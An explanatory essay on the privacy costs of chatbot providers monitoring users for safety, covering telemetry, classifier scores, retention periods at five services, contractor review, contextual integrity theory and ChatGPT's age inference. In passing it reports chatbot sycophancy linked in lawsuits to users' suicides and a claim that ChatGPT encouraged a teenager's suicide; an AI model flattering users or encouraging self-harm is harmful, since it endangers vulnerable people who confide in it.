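# Privacy costs of monitoring AI users for safety

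## What do AI companies record about their users for safety?

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor their users to find children, people who may harm themselves, people who threaten others, and people who want help with fraud, hacking or weapons. To do this, they record what every user types and how every user behaves, and run software over the records. This reduces everyone's privacy, because the records that can reveal a person in danger also contain other users' private information. People describe illnesses, debts and quarrels to a chatbot in more detail than they would ever give a search engine.

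A *provider* is the company that runs an AI service and holds its users' data. *Behavioural telemetry* is the provider's record of what users write and how they use the service, including times, devices, usage patterns and the scores that software computes from this data. *Safety monitoring* is the analysis of telemetry to detect or prevent harm to users or others.

### One message and the data around it

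Suppose an office worker types to a chatbot, "I could kill Daniel for what he did in that meeting. Help me write to HR." The steps that follow come from providers' own documents.

The user's message goes to the provider's servers, which store it with much other data. This telemetry has four layers, only some of which the user can see. The layer most people think of is *content*, which consists of the message, the chatbot's reply, the rest of the conversation, and any file, image or recording the user adds.

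*Account and device data* identify the user. The *US privacy policy* (2026) of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists names, dates of birth, payment details, device identifiers and IP addresses (network addresses that also give a rough location). Companies can collect more on phones. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists contacts, call and message logs, and the names of installed apps among the data Google may collect through its Gemini chatbot.

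*Usage patterns* are when and how often a person uses a service, and which features they use. A year of timestamps can show roughly when someone works and sleeps, though a single one reveals little. Google keeps information about how often someone uses Gemini until they delete their Google account.

*Derived scores* are numbers and labels that the provider's software computes from the other layers, such as the probability that a message is a threat, an estimate that the writer is over 18, or a flag on the account. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) counts them as part of the data that a chat produces. OpenAI names age estimation among its purposes but doesn't include scores in its list of the personal data it collects, perhaps because OpenAI computes them itself. A worker wondering what the company held would think of the sentence about Daniel, but probably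 not of the score attached to it.

### Scores, flags and errors

A *classifier* is a model that scores content or an account for some property, such as a threat of violence or an age under 18. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, uses specially trained versions of Claude for this. According to Christakis, they score conversations in real time, and Anthropic also uses a technique called hierarchical summarisation to condense a user's separate exchanges into a summary of the whole account. The summary helps Anthropic find conduct that isn't apparent from any single message, such as an automated influence campaign. The worker's sentence may therefore be assessed both by itself and as part of the account's history.

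Say a violence classifier gives the sentence 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software reacts only if the score reaches the *threshold* the provider has set. At a threshold of 0.5, the software gives the conversation a *flag*, a mark that it may need action, but at 0.8 it does nothing. If the worker was only venting, the flag is a *false positive*, because it marks someone who does not have the property the classifier is meant to detect. If the worker does intend to attack Daniel and the software does not flag the message, that is a *false negative*.

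Lowering the threshold for flagging users catches more people who intend violence but also flags more who are only angry, and raising it does the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both errors, but an angry worker and a violent one may type the same words. This also makes the errors hard to count, because when a flagged user never hurts anyone, the provider cannot easily tell whether the flag was wrong or the user calmed down.

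### Review, action and deletion

A flag may lead to *human review*, in which the provider's staff or contractors read the conversation. A reviewer who saw the request for help with HR would probably close the case. Other cases end in a ban, an alert to a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's, or a *referral*, a report the provider makes to the police or another authority on its own initiative. OpenAI's policy provides for all of these.

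Closing the case does not delete the record. Suppose the worker used Claude and later deletes the chat. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from its back-end storage within 30 days. But if its automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Christakis calculates that Anthropic could keep text flagged in 2026 until 2028, and its score until 2033.

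Christakis explains that old scores help Anthropic see whether a classifier has begun to flag content more or less often. That is sensible to check, but monthly totals would seem to show it about as well as individual records. Anthropic does not state in its schedule whether a seven-year-old score is still linked to a particular account. It also gives no shorter retention period for flags that a reviewer rejects. As the company words the rule, an automated flag is enough for the longer period to apply.

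A court can suspend the deletion of user data. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a legal order in its litigation with the newspaper required the company to keep consumer ChatGPT content indefinitely, and that requirement ended on 26 September 2025.

### Five services compared

Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, compared five consumer chatbots as they stood on 23 February 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. The comparison is based on privacy policies, help pages and the screens that users see, so it shows what the companies allow themselves to do, but not how many chats their reviewers actually read. The table adds later documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while the rows for Grok and DeepSeek describe February 2026 only.

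| Service | Who may read chats | Ordinary chats | Reviewed or flagged chats | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Staff and contractors under confidentiality agreements | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No separate period for reviewed chats; content behind a ban may stay longer, with no stated limit | Up to 30 days, longer for safety or legal reasons |
| Gemini | Google's reviewers, including trained outside contractors | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Reviewed chats: up to 3 years, even after the user deletes them | 72 hours |
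| Claude | Human reviewers, after Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for de-identified training data | Flagged text: up to 2 years; safety scores: up to 7 years | Outside history and training |
| Grok | "Authorized personnel" | Until the user deletes them, then about 30 days | No separate period | About 30 days, longer for legal, compliance or safety reasons |
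| DeepSeek | Authorised personnel "when necessary" | No period in the comparison | No clear period | None in the comparison |

All five companies reserve the right to have people read chats, but Google is more open about it. It warns Gemini users against entering confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. In February, the other four disclosed human review mostly in help pages and policy text. As far as Christakis could establish, none of the five gives users a practical way to learn whether a reviewer has opened a particular conversation.

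Clearing every Gemini chat does not delete the copies that reviewers have read, because Google stores these separately from the user's account. Even without a link to the account, a chat can contain details that help identify the user. The conversation about Daniel includes a colleague's name and a quarrel at a meeting, and a few more messages would probably reveal the employer.

The table doesn't show which companies keep data longest, because some publish no retention period. Those companies may delete reviewed chats sooner than Anthropic does or keep them longer, and their users can't find out which. Anthropic has the longest period in the table, seven years, but it also has the most detailed schedule.

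### What an opt-out leaves in place

Christakis found that all five services allow some use of consumer chats to improve their models by default. Users can usually turn this off in settings or open a temporary chat, which is kept out of the visible history and training. Neither step normally stops safety processing.

Google says that even in temporary chats, or when the "Keep activity" setting is off, it uses conversations to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". It keeps these conversations for 72 hours but keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, and both rules seem to apply to a temporary chat that a safety reviewer has read. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms for misuse, and may keep temporary chats longer than the usual 30 days for safety reasons. Christakis notes that Anthropic may use a flagged conversation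 to enforce its policies, improve its internal safety models and do safety research, even when the user has opted out of training.

The exception makes sense because, if users could turn off misuse detection, the people it is meant to catch would be the first to do so. This justifies scanning the chats of people who have opted out, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a flagged chat for years or train the next classifier on it. Training on flagged chats also raises problems of its own.

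At OpenAI and xAI, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can allow the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Many users who have opted out presumably click without knowing this.

How long a provider stores data for safety is partly the provider's choice, and large customers have had some success in changing it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models, its most capable at the time, for 30 days on every platform, under the policy in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Business customers could no longer have Anthropic retain nothing. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company withdrew the requirement less than three months later, after those customers objected. By then, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor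 for safety without retaining prompts. Both companies evidently came to think that they could do at least some of this work without storing conversations for a month.

### Contractors, and the limits of safety monitoring

The best-known recent reports of people reading chats are about improving chatbots' replies rather than safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. The job Cox describes does not include looking for dangerous users.

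The reviewers do not see usernames. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, they can see a summary of the user's stored "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers. When asked where it had told users that people were reading their conversations, the company did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page.

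Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin says this applies to users who switch the relevant setting on, but Christakis found it on by default, so the group may include many people who never made a decision about it. The practice is not new. Contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots to improve them said that users shared private information (Smith, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, 2025).

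In each of these cases the purpose was to improve the product, though the boundary with safety is a little blurred. Project Lily's contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less eager to flatter and agree), and plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame sycophancy for users' suicides. Reducing it may well protect people, but a contractor who marks down a flattering reply is judging the chatbot, and the mark doesn't affect the person who wrote the prompt. In safety monitoring, the provider is trying to learn something about a particular user or conversation so that it can act.

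By that test, detecting threats, self-harm and misuse counts as safety monitoring. So does *age inference*, which means estimating a user's age from behaviour and account data without asking for proof. Advertising, personalisation and general model training do not count, and OpenAI's policy lists them as separate purposes, but all of these uses can draw on the same stored text. Depending on the worker's plan and settings, the sentence about Daniel could lead to a threat score, an exercise for a contractor, a saved memory and a better-targeted advertisement.

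## How does contextual integrity judge a flow of information?

The office worker who wrote about killing Daniel gave that sentence to the provider willingly. The provider might then score it, show it to a reviewer or use it to choose an advertisement. Whether each of these uses violates the worker's privacy depends on what privacy is. *Contextual integrity* is the theory that people have privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech proposed it in the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). It is now one of the leading academic theories of privacy.

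### Secrecy, control and appropriate flow

An older view is that privacy means secrecy. On this view, the worker lost some privacy by sending the message and loses a little more with each later reader. The reader's purpose would make no difference, so a paramedic would reduce the worker's privacy as much as a blackmailer.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, objects to defining privacy as stopping the flow of information. Security, convenience and public health all need information to move, so under that definition people will usually conclude that they must give up privacy to get them. On Nissenbaum's account, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor has not given up any privacy.

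Another idea treats privacy as control. In the 1960s, the legal scholar Alan Westin gave its classic statement, that people should determine for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. Online, control now mostly means that a company publishes a policy and the user clicks "agree". In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argued that clearer policies cannot fix this arrangement, because it assumes that people can understand every relevant fact at the moment they agree. Few users who let a provider keep a safety score for seven years could say what they had agreed to.

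Contextual integrity judges a flow of information appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Consent is one of many possible conditions on a flow. Here Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who described society as separate spheres, each with its own rules of justice. Medicine, education, banking and friendship each have their own roles, activities and purposes, and their own expectations about who may learn what. People expect to know how their representatives vote, for example, but not how their neighbours vote. Some of these expectations are law and others are only custom.

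### The five parameters

Nissenbaum describes every flow by five parameters:

- The *subject* is the person whom the information is about.
- The *sender* is whoever passes it on.
- The *recipient* is whoever gets it.
- The *information type* is the kind of information, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a grade.
- The *transmission principle* is the condition under which it passes, such as consent, confidentiality, sale or legal compulsion.

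Suppose a doctor sends a patient's blood results to a specialist in confidence. If the doctor sends them to the patient's employer instead, the flow breaks the norms of medicine, although the other four parameters are the same. The flow also breaks those norms if the specialist buys the results. A description of the flow has to identify people by role, because the norms apply to "doctor" and "employer", not to named individuals.

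A description of a flow has to specify all five parameters. Nissenbaum gives the example of a video camera in a street, which its defenders say shows only what any passer-by could see. The information type and the subjects are indeed the same, but the transmission principle has changed, because people in the street can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching the footage. Nissenbaum also cites two large survey experiments, run with Kirsten Martin, in which people paid attention to all five parameters and understood a description differently when one was missing. The statement "We may share data to keep people safe" omits at least the recipient and the information type.

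There may be a sixth parameter, which is how the recipient uses the information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add it, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Safety monitoring supports Datta's view, because a provider can use the same stored sentence for a new purpose without sending it to anyone outside the company.

### From a new flow to a verdict

The procedure for judging a new practice has five steps. One of Nissenbaum's hypothetical cases, in which the US Census Bureau gives its raw data to the immigration authorities, can illustrate them.

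1. Describe the flow. Households are the subjects, the bureau is the sender, an immigration agency is the recipient, the information is who lives where, and the households have not agreed.
2. Find the setting and its norms. People answer a census on the understanding that the bureau will use the answers for statistics.
3. Mark the departure. Both the recipient and the transmission principle have changed.
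4. Presume a violation. Nissenbaum calls it *prima facie*, meaning that it stands unless somebody gives good enough reasons for the new flow.
5. Weigh the new flow against the old norm, and decide which is morally better.

The weighing has three layers. The first is interests, or who gains and who loses. The second is ethical and political values such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech. Both are familiar from most arguments about privacy, and Nissenbaum adds a third, the purposes of the setting itself. For example, if households expect their census answers to reach immigration officers, some will lie or not answer, and the count will be less accurate. That is a reason against the flow even for someone with no sympathy for the households.

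In medicine, the third layer can support either keeping information confidential or sharing it. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers them and anyone they might infect. The purposes of medicine therefore support confidentiality. But they can also support telling public health officials about an infectious disease against the patient's wishes, to stop it from spreading. So a flow of information can be right even when it breaks a long-standing norm.

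The presumption in step 4 favours established norms because, in Nissenbaum's view, they usually represent a compromise a society has already reached among competing interests. The presumption puts the burden of argument on whoever wants the change, which in safety monitoring is the provider.

### A message about suicide

Suppose a 16-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she has been thinking about suicide, and asks it not to tell her father, who has linked his account to hers. Her message could reach five recipients.

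| Flow | What passes | Transmission principle | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl to the model | Her words | So that the chatbot can answer | Nothing; this is the starting point |
| Provider to its classifier | Her words, which the classifier turns into a risk score | To find users in danger | The purpose, and a new type of information about her |
| Provider to a reviewer | The flagged conversation, perhaps with earlier messages | To decide whether to act | The recipient, who is now a person |
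| Provider to her father | An alert, with or without her words | Because the accounts are linked and the provider thinks she is at risk | The recipient, whom she asked the chatbot not to tell |
| Provider to the police | Her name and location, perhaps the conversation | Because the provider believes there is an emergency | The recipient, who now acts for the state, and the information type, which now includes her identity |

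The girl is the subject in every row. She is also the sender in the first row, and the provider is the sender in the rest. If she had also written about her father's drinking, he would be a subject too.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides police referral into stages in much the same way: conversation, detection, review, referral and later use. Separating the stages matters because a good reason for one flow doesn't automatically justify the next. For example, a provider may be right to report a user to the police, but the state may still be wrong to use the same text to punish that user. Separating the stages also shows how far the information has travelled, even when each step looks small by itself.

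Cheon and colleagues start from the principle that a provider should use a conversation only to answer the user, and must justify any other use. They accept detection and human review for safety if the company discloses the scope and standards of both. In the girl's case, the classifier seems fairly easy to defend because it sends no information outside the company and may lead the chatbot to offer her a crisis line. But it also creates a record about her mental health that she did not write and probably doesn't know exists.

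The case for having a person review a flagged message depends on what the provider might do next. If it might contact a parent or the police, there is a strong reason for review, because the reviewer can catch a classifier's mistake before it reaches them. Review has very little benefit if the provider will only show the user a phone number, and a stranger will still have read her message.

Family norms conflict over whether the father should be told, because parents expect to know when a child is in danger and teenagers expect to have some secrets. In the interviews in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), one parent wanted to be contacted "100%" if a child sent a chatbot a suicidal message. One expert warned that automatic alerts could damage trust, and another would involve parents only as a last resort. A third expected that no young person would willingly use a service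 that logged every conversation for parents. Even a clear norm in favour of telling parents would not settle this girl's case, because her reason for not telling her father also matters. If she is afraid of him, the alert could put her in more danger.

The police are the hardest recipient to justify. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies report only threats against other people to the police, and direct users at risk of self-harm to crisis support or emergency services. Suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions, and fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts even from clinicians. But they don't make this a requirement, partly because US health privacy rules allow disclosure of such a risk to the police. If the girl wrote that she had already hurt herself, and officers could reach her before an ambulance, most people would probably want the provider to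 call the police. The call would still break the same norm, but the third layer of the weighing would now justify it, because she can't get help from anyone if she dies.

Writing the flows out this way also helps the provider see options other than sending everything or nothing. The provider could alert the father without quoting her, ask her to name another adult, or connect her to a counsellor. Each option changes only one parameter.

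### What does a chatbot resemble?

Step 2 requires a setting with known norms, and it isn't obvious which setting a chatbot belongs to. If the girl's chat resembles a diary, nobody should read it, and even running the classifier on it breaks a norm. If it resembles a session with a therapist, assessing her risk is part of the therapist's job. If she had used a school or workplace account, she might expect the school or employer to see some of the chat.

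Nissenbaum faced this problem with search engines and compared them to public libraries, which keep their readers' records confidential. The law professor Diamantis challenges the comparison in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. Diamantis had to show a driver's licence to get a library card, so if a search engine is like a library, it could demand proof of identity before anyone searched. Google would also reject the comparison and describe its users as consumers of a service or an audience for advertisers. Advertisers and website owners would have their own descriptions, and each could be accurate.

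Analogies for chatbots can also support conclusions that the people making them don't intend. A privacy advocate may compare a chatbot to a therapist because therapists keep secrets. But a therapist may have to act to protect someone a patient seriously threatens, so the same comparison supports reporting some users.

How people use chatbots does not settle whether a flow of information is appropriate. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US adults who used ChatGPT. Of these, 96% used it to search for information, 53% discussed work, 47% asked for health or wellness advice and 27% sought mental health support. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that people may tell chatbots more than they would tell another person, perhaps because a chatbot's fluent, humanlike replies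 encourage them to treat it as a confidant. Unlike a human confidant, the system can store and analyse what they say indefinitely.

One reply is to classify each exchange rather than the product. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places, since a setting is medical because of the roles and purposes of the people in it. The norms of banking, for example, still apply when a customer banks online. By the same reasoning, the norms of health would apply when a user asks a chatbot about symptoms, but not when the user asks it to fix a spreadsheet.

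This seems right in principle but is awkward to carry out. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers used to build each system for one application, so its context was fixed before anyone used it. A general-purpose chatbot may handle questions about grammar, law and illness in one afternoon. To apply health norms only to health conversations, a provider must have software read every conversation to find out which ones are about health. *Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running a small model on the user's own device, which works out the context and suggests removing irrelevant personal details before the prompt is sent. That helps with oversharing, but such a tool would leave the girl's suicidal thoughts in the prompt, because they are what her message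 is about.

Cheon and colleagues compare chats with confidential counselling, online posts and private communications such as email, and record where each comparison fails. A chatbot is not a professional with a duty of confidentiality, posts are meant for other people to read, and emails go to a human being. They conclude that private chats should have safeguards like those of counselling and email, because users do not write them for an audience and may ask for help in the middle of any task. Using several analogies is more careful than choosing one, but someone who gave more weight to the resemblance to online posts, which companies routinely monitor, would accept more scanning.

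### Is an inferred trait a new flow?

The girl told the chatbot about her thoughts. Another user might never mention such thoughts, but the provider might still infer the risk from shorter messages, a change in vocabulary and a month of logins at four in the morning. In that case no sender has given the provider anything new, so the company can argue that it has only reasoned about data it already had.

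Nissenbaum uses the idea of a data chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" information from "lower-order" information. The best-known case is the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from their purchases. Customers knew that Target kept a record of what they bought, but were still shocked that it knew about a pregnancy. Nissenbaum rejects the prevailing commercial view that a company that lawfully holds purchase records may hold what it infers from them on the same terms. If a norm allows a company to learn someone's sexual orientation only when that person posts it, then inferring it from a list of friends presumptively breaks the norm, however good the statistics are. She draws a comparison with a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend by pointing out that a farmer can buy the ingredients.

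The norms for an inferred trait do not automatically apply to the data it was inferred from. If they did, a shopping list would have to be treated as a medical record whenever it could reveal a health condition. The inferred trait is a separate type of information and has to be judged separately under the five parameters. A suicide-risk score is therefore health information, even if the provider computed it from timestamps.

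Some labels name categories that did not exist until software produced them. Nissenbaum's example is "rural everlasting", which data brokers invented for poor, older, less educated people in rural areas. A provider's "high-risk account" may be similar. It has no agreed meaning outside the company, so no norm governs who may know it. Nissenbaum would still examine it, because the label sorts people for different treatment, as a diagnosis does.

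Nissenbaum admits that contextual integrity has little to offer on low-level data, such as a single mouse click or set of coordinates, until somebody interprets it. Such data means nothing to most people, so they have no norms about it. Nissenbaum replies that rival theories are no better off, since nobody can explain why a piece of data deserves protection, or give meaningful consent to its use, without knowing what it reveals. This is a fair point against the rivals, but much behavioural telemetry is data of this sort, and a provider has to decide whether to collect it before anyone knows what it will reveal.

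Researchers have started to add inference to the scheme explicitly. *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) audited "skills", add-ons that let AI assistants use a person's files and accounts. It recorded the five parameters and whether each skill derived a new sensitive trait. Of 563 skills that handled personal data, the system flagged 307 for at least one possible violation of some kind. Its verdicts matched those of three human annotators in 83.2% of the cases that could be resolved, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So even with the parameters written out, it is hard to judge consistently whether a flow is appropriate.

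### Habit, power and new norms

Critics worry that the procedure protects whatever people are used to, because it starts from existing norms. Some norms are bad, such as a workplace's long-standing practice of letting managers ask women whether they plan to have children. Nissenbaum replies that the presumption in favor of existing norms is only a starting point, and that the weighing is meant to let a better practice defeat an old norm. Nissenbaum also concedes that long-standing practices may reflect the wishes of the powerful more than a fair compromise, and hopes the analysis will expose this.

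Diamantis raises a worse possibility, that companies can change the norms. A sudden change provokes protest, but a series of small steps may not, and each new practice then becomes the norm against which people judge the next. Nissenbaum saw the problem in 2010, and Diamantis quotes her remark that the framework seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". Diamantis adds that court errors would tend to accumulate in companies' favor. A company can slightly adjust a flow that a judge wrongly forbids and try again, but when a judge wrongly allows a flow, people get used to it and the next judge finds a norm that permits it.

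Providers disclose human review of chats mostly in policies and help pages. If users come to assume that strangers read their conversations, an analyst who looked only at expectations would find nothing wrong with the practice. The third layer offers some protection because it considers the purposes of a setting, which don't change as easily as expectations do. For example, if a teenager says nothing about suicide because she assumes that someone is reading, the fact that she expected a reader doesn't make her any better off.

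But Nissenbaum doesn't rank the values to be weighed, such as freedom, security and efficiency, and Diamantis argues that so open a list favours whoever can pay for better lawyers. Diamantis is criticising contextual integrity as a rule for courts, and acknowledges that every alternative may be worse. It does look too loose for that purpose, but the objection matters much less when it is used to find out what a provider has changed and to make the provider give reasons, because that depends mostly on the first three steps.

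A new technology may have no settled norms to start from, and Ngong and colleagues call establishing such norms an open problem. In 2019, Nissenbaum relaxed the procedure so that when no earlier practice makes a good comparison, an analyst can describe the flow and go directly to considering interests, values and purposes. Someone must still make the judgment, and all the candidates for that role have drawbacks.

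Diamantis expects judges to treat the policies that providers write as evidence of what both sides expected. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues saw the danger of this in their own audit, because a skill's author writes the description of its purpose and could justify almost anything by making that description broad enough. They therefore added a fixed rule that health data, passwords and other people's confidences must stay on the user's device unless the skill asks for consent. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models often uses the terms of contextual integrity without adopting its basic commitments, which could lead to wrong conclusions and poorly designed protections.

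Cheon and colleagues are more open than most about their starting principle, that a chat is for answering the user. They say it is their own moral choice and not a norm they observed among users, so readers can see where they might disagree. They defend the principle by arguing that chats often contain confidences and that companies have far more information and power than users do.

### What users say they would accept

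The other obvious candidates are the users. Tran and colleagues gave each of their 300 respondents 30 *vignettes*, short descriptions of something happening to their ChatGPT conversations. Respondents rated each one on whether the use was appropriate and on whether it would concern them, so the study collected 9,000 judgements on each question. A computer varied seven factors at random:

- who received the conversations, such as a hospital, an insurer or a government agency
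- whether the recipient was in the United States, the European Union or China
- the purpose, from personalising advertising to fighting terrorism
- which conversations were involved
- whether the user had been asked for consent, only informed, or neither
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether identifying details had been removed

Respondents generally disliked what they read, rating it on average 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Only consent, the removal of identifying details and anonymisation made a detectable difference. Not being told at all lowered appropriateness by about 4 points compared with being asked for consent. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2 points, and failing to anonymise by a little over 1. Consent and the removal of identifying details also reduced concern, but the effect of anonymisation on concern narrowly missed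 statistical significance.

These effects are real but small. By the study's estimates, a vignette in which an American hospital receives the conversations to improve people's experience with AI would score about 41 for appropriateness with all three protections and about 34 with none, both below the midpoint. Informing users raised scores about as much as asking for their consent, which is odd if respondents mainly wanted a choice. The vignettes mention that the company asked for consent but not that the user agreed, so some respondents may have seen little difference between the two conditions.

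Neither the recipient of the data nor the purpose of sharing it had a detectable effect on acceptability. Respondents found sharing chats to fight terrorism or assess mental health no more acceptable than sharing them to improve the experience of using AI. This is surprising because, under contextual integrity, the recipient should be one of the parameters that matter most. It also differs from the earlier experiments that Nissenbaum cites. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of chats, or may draw distinctions that the study did not include. Fatigue could also have affected the answers, since the median respondent finished the whole survey in 17.5 minutes, which leaves less than 35 seconds for each vignette.

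"No detectable effect" does not rule out a modest one. The estimate for fighting terrorism was 1.4 points lower than for improving the experience of AI, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. That purpose may therefore make sharing somewhat less acceptable, but it is unlikely to make it more acceptable by much more than a point, which is less than the estimated benefit of removing identifying details.

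The more serious limit for safety monitoring is that the conversations in every vignette "were shared with" an outside organisation. None of the vignettes describes a provider scanning chats on its own servers, and none mentions anyone in danger. Someone who objects to a government agency using their chats to assess mental health might still want a reviewer to act on the girl's message. A test closer to safety monitoring would keep the provider as the recipient and vary the danger, the type of information and whether a person or a classifier reads it.

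Even a perfect survey would measure people's preferences, which are not the same as norms. In another passage that Diamantis quotes, Martin and Nissenbaum call popular opinion "but one determinant" of legitimate expectations. Many patients with an infectious disease would rather nobody reported it, but health officials are still right to want to know. A majority might also support monitoring an unpopular minority more closely, but that would not make the monitoring appropriate.

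## What does it cost to infer age from behaviour?

A cashier who sells alcohol looks at the customer, asks for a card if the customer seems young, reads the date of birth and hands the card back. A chatbot provider can't see its customers, and a teenager who wants the adult version can type a false date of birth. Some providers therefore infer age from users' behaviour instead of relying on proof.

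### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI announced its age-prediction system in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), saying that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflict. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued a few weeks earlier, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

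OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) names four signals that the model uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also names the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI never presented the January list as complete, so the model may have used topics from the beginning. Topics are a more sensitive signal than the other four because they come from what people write.

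If the model estimates that an account may belong to someone under 18, ChatGPT switches it to a teen experience. OpenAI says it does the same when it isn't confident about the user's age or has incomplete information. The teen experience reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. The account stays open, and OpenAI stops showing advertisements in it.

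OpenAI repeats the prediction, so it can later move an account from the adult experience to the teen one. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. Users who don't verify can usually keep using ChatGPT with the teen restrictions.

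Other services infer age from different records. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* puts YouTube's models in the same category as ChatGPT's because they analyse how a person uses the site. Instagram has tried a similar tool, and according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, adults have complained that both services took them for minors. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues note in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) that some platforms scan posts or networks of friends for signs that a user is a child. ChatGPT's equivalent record is the user's past questions, some of which they may never have asked another person.

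### How often is the estimate wrong?

There is very little public evidence on how well age inference works. Lueks and colleagues, who compared the main ways of checking age online, found no clear data and doubt that behaviour can easily separate a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Neither Biometric Update nor TechRadar gives an error rate for age inference on YouTube or Instagram, and OpenAI published none when it launched its own system.

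Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays a finding by *The Wall Street Journal* that ChatGPT's age-prediction system at one point classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT every week, that would mean millions of errors. OpenAI replied that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. It is hard to say whether 12% was a good result without knowing how many adults the system classed as minors at the time, since a company can always miss fewer minors by restricting more adults.

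An outside test in October 2026 produced a worse result. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers registered accounts as belonging to adults and then used them as a teenager might. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that over a week they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in one reply, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen experience.

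This test doesn't give an error rate. The testers were only posing as teenagers, so their hours and habits may have looked adult, and a week may be too short for a model that relies on patterns over time. But a plain statement of age should be much stronger evidence than a login time. If the system cannot act on a stated age, analysing the subtler signals of every other user is hard to justify. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since strengthened the system and now keeps checking new signals. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much this helped. The NYU Stern Center had called for external audits of the system before it launched.

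The evidence about the opposite error, mistaking adults for minors, is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar found that ChatGPT had put some adults, including paying subscribers, in teen mode. The publication suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers may contribute. If so, the adults affected could include teachers and parents.

### Who bears the errors?

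A 17-year-old in the last year of school and a 19-year-old at university may both log in after lunch, ask for help with essays and stop at midnight. A model that infers age from this behaviour will give them about the same score. A threshold low enough to label the 17-year-old a minor will therefore label the 19-year-old a minor too. If OpenAI raises the threshold enough to avoid that mistake, the 17-year-old will get the adult version.

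OpenAI defaults to the teen experience when it is unsure of a user's age. This amounts to a low threshold for treating someone as a minor, which protects more minors but sends more adults to Persona. The institute's test is hard to reconcile with that rule, because an account with a week of history, an adult date of birth and an owner who says they are 13 is surely a case of doubt. One possible explanation is that the model gives the stated date of birth a lot of weight. OpenAI also has a financial reason to avoid labelling too many people as minors, since it shows minors no advertisements, but there is no public evidence that this has affected the threshold.

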